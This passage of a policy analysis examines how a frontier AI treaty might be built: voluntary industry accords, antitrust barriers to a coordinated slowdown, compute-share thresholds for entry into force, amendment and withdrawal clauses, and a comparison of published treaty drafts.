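- have an outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results

The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards. They wrote, in text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not choose a common auditor or a single way of testing, so each company can pick its own. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."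 None of the four promises requires anyone to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed five principles for an American law. One, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, is a speed limit on using new AI models to build their successors, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally, as Parekh reports, and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These are the most concrete steps in any of the texts, but only Anthropic has taken them, and it can reverse them.

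A president's signature does not turn a pledge by companies into a treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected a stronger claim to treaty status in 1952, after Iran had nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Britain argued that the company's 1933 contract with Iran was also a treaty between the two governments, because it had settled a dispute that Britain had taken to the League of Nations. The court ruled that Iran owed Britain nothing under the contract, because Britain had not signed it.

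China is in the same position with the White House accord. If Google stopped its audits tomorrow, China could not claim that the United States had broken a promise to it. Chinese developers have promised nothing under the accord. A company that lied about its audits might still face legal trouble in the United States, where the law forbids businesses to deceive customers or investors. But the penalty would be only for the deception, and a company could usually avoid it by announcing that it had changed its policy.

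The companies' support for pacing did not win over the two main governments either. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back.

### Whether developers should have a formal role

The first argument for including developers is that few outsiders could set a compute threshold or design an inspection without their knowledge of training. Developers will also have to comply with whatever the treaty requires, and they may comply more willingly if they helped to shape it. They can also act long before the treaty is ratified. If all of this is right, it seems foolish to exclude them from making the treaty.

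Relying on firms' knowledge risks capture, where a regulator comes to see a problem as the industry does. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports. If developers were the only technical advisers, such a ban might never be considered. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

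Governments can also get some of this knowledge from their own testing institutes, former employees and embedded evaluators. But evaluators can be captured too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and reports that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Even without the alleged ties, an evaluator with a contract that size has a reason not to upset the client. A treaty could have governments choose the evaluators and charge developers for their work.

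Developers' willingness to comply is also less reassuring if they favour rules that protect them from competitors. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies and threaten open-source models, because only large firms could afford to comply. That depends on the rule. A cap on very large training runs mostly restricts the incumbents, since a start-up can't afford such a run anyway. Mandatory audits before release are more of a problem, because an audit may cost a small firm almost as much as a large one. A compute threshold could exempt small firms for a while, but more of them would cross it as computing gets cheaper.

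A treaty may have to give incumbent firms some advantage to win their support. Chemical companies backed the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it protected their exports, and the convention was still useful.

Anthropic's evaluators and six-week delay show that developers can act early, but they may not keep their promises when a rival pulls ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it now reserves a pause for when it has a significant lead. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. Both policies are a good reason to want a treaty, though they are understandable for a company acting alone, which might lose its business and see someone less careful build the same model.

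Overall, the argument supports giving developers a hearing but not a vote. Their engineers could sit on an expert panel with independent researchers and declare their interests, and companies could comment on drafts as observers. States would still need to negotiate the difficult clauses without the companies. The comments should be public, because a firm that cannot speak at the conference will lobby its government privately, where nobody can answer it. Firms can take voluntary action without any role in the talks.

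A government can undo this by putting company employees on its own delegation, as the United States has done at international telecoms conferences. An AI treaty conference could forbid that, as the tobacco guidelines do, or at least require each delegation to say who pays its members.

### Why firms cannot simply agree to slow down

If developers agreed among themselves to slow down, they might break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see such a pact as a restriction on output, which courts normally treat like price fixing. If the agreement's only purpose is to limit production, it is illegal, however good the reasons for it. If the limit is part of a legitimate joint project, a court weighs the benefits against the harm. Developers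 would therefore be safer if they did safety research together but each set its own timetable.

In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for limiting competition among engineers. An American engineering society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that Congress had already decided that competition was good, and that the engineers could not argue otherwise. Developers who claimed that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

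European law is no easier. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that limit "technical development", with some exceptions. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers were holding back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI developers would say they were preventing harm. The Commission would still want to know why competitors were agreeing on how fast to innovate.

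Amodei acknowledges the problem and suggests, in a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes, "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They have some reason for suspicion, because competitors allowed to discuss training schedules can easily go on to discuss prices or customers, and a general waiver would make that hard to police. An existing American law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight.

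A treaty would avoid much of this difficulty, because a developer that obeys a legal limit is not making a deal with its rivals. Developers may also lobby together for such a limit, since American courts generally protect joint requests to government, even when the companies would profit from the result. Embedded evaluators also require no agreement between competitors.

To carry out a treaty, governments might still need developers to coordinate, for example by scheduling large training runs so that a small team of inspectors could attend each one. Oil is a useful precedent. In 1974, after the Arab embargo, a group of importing countries agreed to share oil in an emergency. Companies owned most of the tankers and knew where the oil was, so governments needed them to plan the sharing together. The next year Congress gave American oil companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they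 did under the plan. To use it, companies must follow an agreement that the government has approved and keep records of their meetings, and antitrust officials monitor those meetings. The defence does not cover anything else the companies agree on.

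## Which ratifications bring the treaty into force, and who may change it later

A treaty's closing clauses set out which ratifications will bring it into force. They can require ratification by a minimum number of states, by named states, or by states that together account for a set share of whatever the treaty regulates. Each choice gives different governments the power to keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

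### A number of states

Article 30 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

The convention is not yet in force. On 23 October the Dutch government's treaty database still listed only the EU's ratification, and no second one has been reported since. The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from members of the Council of Europe, because the EU isn't a member. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from members. Those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed, because the EU joined in place of France, Germany and its other member countries. If four of the 19 ratified in December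 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Those four could be Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, none of which has a frontier developer. This matters fairly little for a human rights treaty, because each government mostly makes promises about people under its own authority, and those promises are worth having whoever else joins. A treaty on incident reports could also start with five governments, but a cap on training could not, because five small states would be promising not to do something they could not do anyway.

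Even five ratifications have proved hard to reach. Portfolio suggests that some governments may be in no hurry to ratify because entry into force would start the work of the conference of the parties, which would monitor how they carry out the convention. Hoxtell, in GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, sees the same conference as a reason to ratify early, since the first parties will design how it works. So far only the EU has acted on that reasoning.

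### A list of states

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear reactors and took part in the talks. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. More than 170 states have ratified, but any one of the nine could hold up the treaty alone.

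The negotiators included the list because several nuclear powers did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But naming a reluctant state can make it more reluctant. India resented a clause that put pressure on it to join, and this was one of its reasons for blocking the text in Geneva.

The treaty has still done some good. Its signatories built a network of about three hundred monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests, and no other country is known to have tested between 1998 and 2025. But they cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force. Signatories of an AI treaty could likewise train inspectors and test their equipment before it took effect, but no developer would have to let them in.

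An AI treaty could have a much shorter list, with only the United States and China on it. Each would get a veto that it more or less has already, since neither is likely to accept a cap that doesn't bind the other. But a list made in 2026 could miss a country that matters by 2030, such as a Gulf state that had built enormous data centres.

### A share of the activity

To enter into force, the Montreal Protocol needed ratifications from at least eleven parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it limited. American negotiators had asked for 90%, which would have let either Japan or the Soviet Union block the protocol alone. With the lower threshold, it entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after its adoption.

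A share formula protects a state that ratifies early. The treaty does not bind it until enough of its competitors have joined, so it does not have to restrict its own industry while theirs carries on. A higher threshold gives more protection but also gives more states a veto over the treaty's entry into force.

An entry-into-force threshold can also give a middling state unexpected power. The Kyoto Protocol required, among other things, ratifications from industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had about 36% and Russia about 17%, so the protocol could take effect if one of them stayed out, but not if both did. President Bush rejected it in 2001, so the protocol then needed Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the EU agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

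For AI, the obvious measure of activity is computing power. Suppose a treaty enters into force once its parties hold at least a share *T* of the world's total. A state with a share *s* can block the treaty alone by staying out if *T* is greater than 1 − *s*, because all the other states together hold only 1 − *s*.

If the United States had a 75% share, China 15%, the EU 5% and everyone else 5%, the United States could block any threshold above 25%, China any above 85%, and the EU any above 95%. The two-thirds threshold that worked for ozone would be a strange choice here, because ratification by the United States would be both necessary and sufficient to meet it. Adding a minimum of eleven parties would change little, because the United States and ten small allies could bring the treaty into force without China.

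At a threshold between 75% and 85%, the treaty needs ratification by the United States and some other states, but China need not be among them. Above 85%, it needs both the United States and China, and up to 90% those two alone are enough. On these figures, a drafter who wanted to require both powers without giving any other state a veto would choose a threshold of about 88%.

### Whose computing power

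That answer depends on uncertain shares. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion article, gives the same 75, 15 and 5% without a source. The figures probably come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, which estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China had 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only systems that researchers could verify. The EU's share has the least evidence behind it. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, puts it below 5%.

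Epoch's newer estimate is a better source. It uses customs records and domestic production, and covers chips instead of known clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports from the same research that the United States received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, up from 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024.

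These figures all count chips by location. Counting them by the owner's home state gives a different result, because American companies own a great deal of computing power abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, found that American operators accounted for 48% of the investment, and for 56% in AI-specific projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that, at the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies just over 5%.

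| How shares are counted | US share | US can block above | China's share | China can block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figures | 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |
| By location, supplied since 2022 | 72% | 28% | about 10% | about 90% |
| By owner's home state, end of 2025 | at least 71% | 29% or less | just over 5% | just under 95% |

The counting method affects China's position but hardly changes the American one. A threshold of 88% would require China's ratification on the illustrative figures, but not on either of the better estimates. To be sure of requiring it when counting by owner, drafters would need a threshold of about 95%, and at that level the EU or a couple of Gulf states might also be able to block the treaty.

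China's 5% share also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Adding them would raise its share by owner to 7 or 8%. But China would be unlikely to cite smuggled chips as evidence of its importance, and the United States would probably refuse to count them.

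A country's share depends on what is measured. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the electrical power drawn by AI chips at about 11%, which is higher than its share of computing power because Chinese chips do less work per watt. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that in 2024 the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity, almost exactly two-thirds. If the treaty set a two-thirds threshold, rounding would decide whether the United States could bring it into force alone.

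AI developers also often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Chinese developers get about a fifth of their computing power remotely, mostly from data centres abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the United States, Malaysia and China all have a claim to the same chips.

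The new UN shipping organisation faced this problem in 1959, when it had to elect a safety committee that included the eight "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia had the third-largest fleet and Panama the eighth, but the members elected neither, because foreigners owned most of those ships. The next year, the International Court of Justice said that fleets should be measured by registration, partly for convenience, since anyone can look up a ship's flag, while its real owner may be hard to find.

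For AI, the choice of measure should probably depend on the duties the treaty imposes. If each state has to regulate data centres on its territory, chips should be counted by location, because the treaty works only where the chips are. If each state answers for its own companies wherever they train, as a sponsor would, it makes more sense to count chips by the owner's home state. The United States has just used a version of the second test. Its November rule on renting chips to China, ChinaTalk explains, applies to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, including a subsidiary in Singapore. Counting chips by who rents them would come closest to measuring what a training cap restricts, but there are hardly any figures for this.

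The drafters should list each country's share of computing power in an annex, measured at a fixed date, as the Montreal Protocol used 1986. Otherwise governments will argue about the shares after every large purchase. If the drafters want to require both the United States and China, naming them would be more honest than choosing a percentage that happens to include them. A share formula would still be useful for the other countries. For example, the treaty could require ratification by the two powers and by countries that hold half of the remaining computing power.

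### How a compute threshold ages

The total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. This growth may slow somewhat. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that quarterly chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Over time, a fixed compute threshold becomes too low or too high, depending on its purpose. If governments want reports on only the largest training runs, they may want to raise the threshold, because it will cover more and more ordinary runs. If they want to prevent dangerous abilities from appearing, they may have to lower it, because better methods let developers do more with the same computation. The treaty therefore needs a procedure that can quickly raise or lower the threshold.

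The Council of Europe's convention has the slowest procedure. Under Article 28, a party can propose an amendment, the Council's Committee of Ministers can approve it, and it enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it. One parliament can delay an amendment for everyone, and each new party adds another potential veto. This may not matter for principles such as transparency, but the procedure would be close to useless for changing a compute threshold.

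The Montreal Protocol can be changed in two ways. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. Governments adopted an amendment on refrigerant gases in Kigali in October 2016, and the US Senate approved it almost six years later. Changing the limits on a chemical already in the protocol takes only an adjustment, which a party must propose at least six months before a meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after the official notification. In 1992, the parties used an adjustment to end halon production six years earlier than planned.

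In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps them reach consensus, because a government that expects to lose it has a reason to settle.

Shipping treaties use tacit acceptance, where silence counts as agreement. Under the main convention on safety at sea, adopted in 1974, a committee can adopt a technical amendment by a two-thirds vote. The parties then have at least a year to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors have half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for everyone except the objectors. An earlier version of the convention required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force.

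After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to make ships and ports adopt security plans. They adopted the rules in December 2002 and had them in force by July 2004. This is a decent precedent for AI, since most of the duties fell on private companies and a shock had created the demand for rules.

But a year and a half is a long time to wait to change a compute threshold. At Emberson's rate, world compute capacity grows by about 80% in the six months that an adjustment takes after notification, about sixfold in the eighteen months that tacit acceptance takes, and about 7.5-fold in 617 days, the time between the EU's signature and ratification of the AI convention. So tacit acceptance is not much faster than one rather slow ratification, but it ends on a known date, whereas the slowest parliament can indefinitely delay an amendment that needs ratification.

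The right to object is also a serious problem for a cap. If China objected to a lower cap, it would keep the old one, and the United States would then have little reason to observe the new one. If drafters copied the tonnage rule but counted computing power instead, the United States could defeat any change alone, while China could only exempt itself. Tacit acceptance would work better for matters such as the format of incident reports, where one party using a different format does little harm. For the cap, an adjustment that binds everyone would work better, though the two main powers would surely insist that it require both their approvals.

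When a treaty makes it easy for a decision to take effect, opponents will fight harder to stop the decision. In October 2025 the members of the UN shipping organisation were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have entered into force by tacit acceptance. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs and visa restrictions, and the members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

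Drafters could avoid some of these fights by writing the changes into the treaty at the start. The original Montreal Protocol scheduled a freeze followed by cuts of 20% and then 50%. An AI treaty could similarly lower its cap by a fixed percentage every year unless the parties decided otherwise. The percentage would be a guess, but keeping the cap fixed would also mean guessing that a number chosen today will still be right in three years.

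### Whether later decisions become national law

A legislator could fairly object that this takes away her consent. She votes for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and two years later a meeting of foreign governments lowers it to 10²⁶, which stops a company in her district from training its next model. She never voted for that number, and her constituents cannot vote out the people who chose it.

American courts have partly answered this objection. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop using it by 2005, except for critical uses that the parties approved each year. In 2004 the parties decided how much American farmers and other users could have. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued its own rule, and an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued because it thought the rule allowed more than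 the parties had approved.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the environmental group's claim, holding that the parties' decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. If they were, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to change a treaty without the Senate, and either would raise serious constitutional questions. The court preferred to read the protocol as a continuing political commitment, which left other governments able to object to the EPA's rule through diplomacy.

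If the parties lowered an AI cap, an American developer could probably ignore the lower cap until Congress, or an agency authorized by Congress, adopted it. This should reassure American legislators but not China.

The ruling is limited because it comes from one appeals court and concerned decisions on exemptions, which are legally weaker than the adjustments that the protocol itself makes binding. It also doesn't help legislators elsewhere. The Council decides the EU's position in a treaty body that adopts binding decisions, and the European Parliament has only a right to be informed.

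The better answer is the American ozone statute, in which Congress told the EPA in 1990 to speed up its own phase-out if the parties sped up theirs. After the adjustment on halon, the agency proposed a rule, took public comments, and made the new date binding on American companies in December 1993. Elected legislators had allowed for this in advance, and Congress could have stopped it by passing another law.

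An AI statute could do the same for a compute threshold, perhaps within bounds. For example, Congress might let an agency adopt any new cap between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP and require a new vote for anything outside that range. Legislators would then have voted on the range, though still not on the exact cap.

### When the limits should end

Most proposals for a cap assume that it will be lifted one day, but few say when. Finke (2026) takes up that question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In his scenario, the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement to cap training computation. Some states outside the agreement can also develop AI, but much less well. The parties see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, but also expect large economic gains from it. The United States is about seven months ahead of China. No party can switch off another's data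 centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

These assumptions are generous, since neither Washington nor Beijing has shown that level of alarm, though Finke does not count on any of the technical enforcement that some proposals rely on.

Finke then looks at how earlier treaties end. The table shows the main terms, with one correction. Finke lists the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty requires three.

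| Treaty | Duration | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years at first | Two years' notice, without a reason |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first | Three months, for extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months, for extraordinary events |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, for extraordinary events |
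| START (1991) | 15 years, then extensions of five | Six months, for extraordinary events |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months, for extraordinary events, but not during an armed conflict |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after the first three |
| Ozone treaties (1985 and 1987) | Unlimited | One year, after the first four |

None of them has a test for when the problem is solved and the whole treaty can end. They mostly cover a state that wants to leave while the problem remains. The omission is not very surprising for nuclear weapons, which nobody expects to become safe, but it is a gap for AI, where the parties want the benefits and are waiting for better safety methods.

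Finke compares several ways to decide when the cap should end. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last year preparing an enormous training run. A period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that ending the cap was safe, since the dangerous models would not yet exist, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced enough, but its members might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments they advised.

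His recommendation combines some of these in an agreement that would last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would then have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the 1985 ozone convention, which put off restrictions until governments knew more, but his restrictions would start immediately and only the conditions for easing them would be settled later.

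Requiring the parties' acceptance is meant to keep the organisation from being too strict or too lax. But NATO has 32 members, so with China there would be 33 governments to satisfy, and Finke suggests that a smaller group might decide instead. It is more worrying that the cap lapses without agreement, because a government that wanted it to end would only have to reject the conditions and then the extension. If world computing power kept growing at Emberson's rate, it would be almost 400 times as great after five years, and a sudden lapse would release a good part of that at once. It might be better for the cap to rise in small steps by default, which is how Finke himself imagines an orderly relaxation.

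Still, a short term could make the treaty possible. The SALT I Interim Agreement also lasted five years, and it passed Congress easily. When it expired in 1977 without a successor, both governments announced they would keep observing its limits while they negotiated.

### Leaving early

Finke would also let a party withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty suddenly gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes about a year, but one developer has finished a frontier data centre in around four months, the shortest time so far. The notice period should let parties leave the treaty before the outsider catches up. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in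 a study he cites.

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. He acknowledges that governments could allow more time if they monitored chips well enough to detect a rival's data centre in advance, and would need less if construction got faster.

Even in his scenario, four months may be shorter than necessary. After building the data centre, the outsider still has to train the model, and a run at the cap would only match what the parties are already allowed to do. Six months' notice would probably do them little harm, and it would give the other parties more time to respond if a government left simply to get ahead. Requiring "extraordinary events" would do little to prevent such a withdrawal, because the departing state usually judges for itself what is extraordinary. North Korea cited American hostility when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003,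 and many governments still do not recognise its departure.

If a major power left, the treaty would by default still bind the other parties. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because it no longer has the number of parties it needed to enter into force. If an AI treaty had required ratification by the United States and China, and the United States then left, China would remain bound. It would presumably leave too, but it would have to give four months' notice, and American developers would have a head start during that time if the two notice periods did not overlap.

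Under the Washington Naval Treaty, if any party gave notice, the treaty ended for all of them two years later. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits on every navy lapsed at the end of 1936. An AI treaty could apply this rule only to the states it cannot do without. If either the United States or China gave notice, the other could leave on the same day as the first, while a smaller party's exit would change nothing for the rest. This would be fairer to the state that had not planned to withdraw, and it might make the first state hesitate, since it could no longer expect a period in which only it was free to exceed the cap.

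## What the published treaty drafts assign to whom

Researchers have drafted or outlined several versions of a frontier AI treaty, but governments have not begun to negotiate one. The researchers describe what would happen once the treaty was in force in much more detail than how states would reach that point.

### Two drafts to prevent superintelligence

The two most complete texts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a paper by four MIRI researchers, keeps most of that draft's articles but puts different governments in charge.

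Both drafts are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people can do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The articles define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They ban some AI research and all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and require governments to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance. States must also move every cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sites that inspectors can monitor.

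In the website draft, all parties meet at least once a year and have one vote each, but a fifteen-member Executive Council takes most of the important decisions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) always have seats, and the parties elect the other ten members by region. Nobody has a veto and most decisions need only a majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the other five.

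In the paper, the council starts with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto what the technical staff do. Other parties can suggest amendments, but only the council can adopt them, and they take effect as soon as the council's members agree. A Swiss laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present in its data centre.

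Scher and colleagues argue that such a council matches the real distribution of power and can change the rules quickly. They expect the two governments to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. The council could also admit more members. But because it decides by consensus, either power could block a challenge inspection on its own soil. In the website draft, a majority of the council could order one. The paper partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own verification, using everything the technical staff learn.

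Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it would struggle to join an AI treaty. MIRI's researchers would copy the arrangement that applies to Taiwan for nuclear weapons. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Under a similar arrangement for AI, Taiwan would take on heavy obligations without having a vote.

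As a last resort, both drafts would also let a party sabotage or bomb a data centre where someone was trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that never consented to the treaty. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined it, so the drafts rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many governments would dispute that this right covers an attack on a data centre that has not yet harmed anyone.

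### Three other designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty to reduce the risks of malicious use and of malfunction, including the risk that people lose control of an AI. Developers could keep training models above a compute threshold as long as AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were convinced that the risk was acceptable. Otherwise, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals that the paper reviews suggest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

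A government that doubts the danger could sign this treaty more easily than a ban, because its developers would lose little if the tests went well. But deciding what should convince an institute is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the British institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. An institute might therefore pause every frontier model or none, depending on how strict it is.

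The institutes are also national bodies, and some may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country. They would then have to accept each other's results. China, for example, would depend on American government employees to evaluate OpenAI's models. The proposal has no rule for settling disagreements between institutes.

José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas proposed a framework convention in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024). According to a summary by Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment international law. Under their proposal, states would agree on broad duties first and add the details in protocols. To keep the convention from being too vague, it would list the possible protocols, with timetables for negotiating them, and create an institution for verification at the start.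 It would offer states market access and a share of AI's benefits as incentives to join.

Belfield is the most willing to let frontier development continue. He wants governments to be confident that it is secure, with little misuse and widely shared benefits, and suggests four institutions:

- national regulators, who might eventually have to approve each frontier training run in advance
- an International AI Agency, which would harmonise national rules, check compliance and promote access to AI
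- a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries without rules certified by the agency could not import advanced chips
- a public-private partnership led by the United States and its allies, which would carry out frontier training itself

The agency could start without formal talks. It would grow out of AI summits and cooperation between safety institutes, beginning with tests of new models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The partnership would start with a pilot and later absorb other projects, and agreements with adversaries would come last. MIRI's paper has the opposite order, with the United States and China starting together. Belfield's route can begin without China, but by the time anyone offered China an agreement, China might see the partnership mainly as a rival to beat.

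### The answers compared

| Question | MIRI website draft | MIRI paper | Conditional treaty | Framework convention (as summarised) | Belfield's institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the talks? | Not addressed | US and Chinese leaders, in one possible scenario | Not addressed | Not in the summary | No formal opening; the agency grows out of summits |
| Who negotiates? | Not addressed | US and China lead, others join | Not addressed | Not in the summary | Governments at summits, with safety institutes on technical matters |
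| Whose consent is needed? | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not in the summary | Not addressed |
| Who decides after entry into force? | Council of fifteen, usually by majority | US and China, by consensus | Safety institutes judge the risk; no voting rule | An international institution; vote not in the summary | The agency sets standards; no voting rule |
| Who may change the threshold? | Director-General for 30 days, then a council majority | Director-General for 30 days, then both powers | Safety institutes | Presumably the parties, through a protocol | National regulators, perhaps harmonised by the agency |
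| How does it reach developers? | States ban large runs; the agency monitors chips and can order a pause | States ban large runs; inspectors from both powers approve smaller ones | States enforce pauses; cloud companies report customers' computing use | Not in the summary | National approval of runs, with access to chips as the incentive |

Leaving out consent is partly reasonable, since each state's constitution determines whose approval it needs. But neither of MIRI's drafts has an article on how many ratifications are needed for the treaty to enter into force, even though some of their deadlines are counted from that date. For example, states would have 120 days after entry into force to register their chip clusters.

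The rules on amendment also affect how hard it would be to win consent. Under MIRI's paper, an American senator would be approving both the present text and any replacement that a later president and the Chinese government agreed on. The Senate would probably insist on seeing amendments first. The website draft is safer for legislators. An amendment passes only if every party accepts it or, when the Executive Council recommends it, if no party rejects it within ninety days. A parliament worried about a recommended amendment would have those ninety days to make its government object.

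### Lowering a threshold after an efficiency gain

Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with 7.2 times less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, saved that much. A run of about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP would now achieve what used to take 10²⁴, so the ban should fall to the lower number. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the decision would go through these steps:

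1. Under Article IV, the developer's government reports the run in advance and supplies the training code, so the agency has a chance to notice the new method.
2. Under Article XIII, the agency tests the finished model and finds that it is much more capable than its training computation would suggest.
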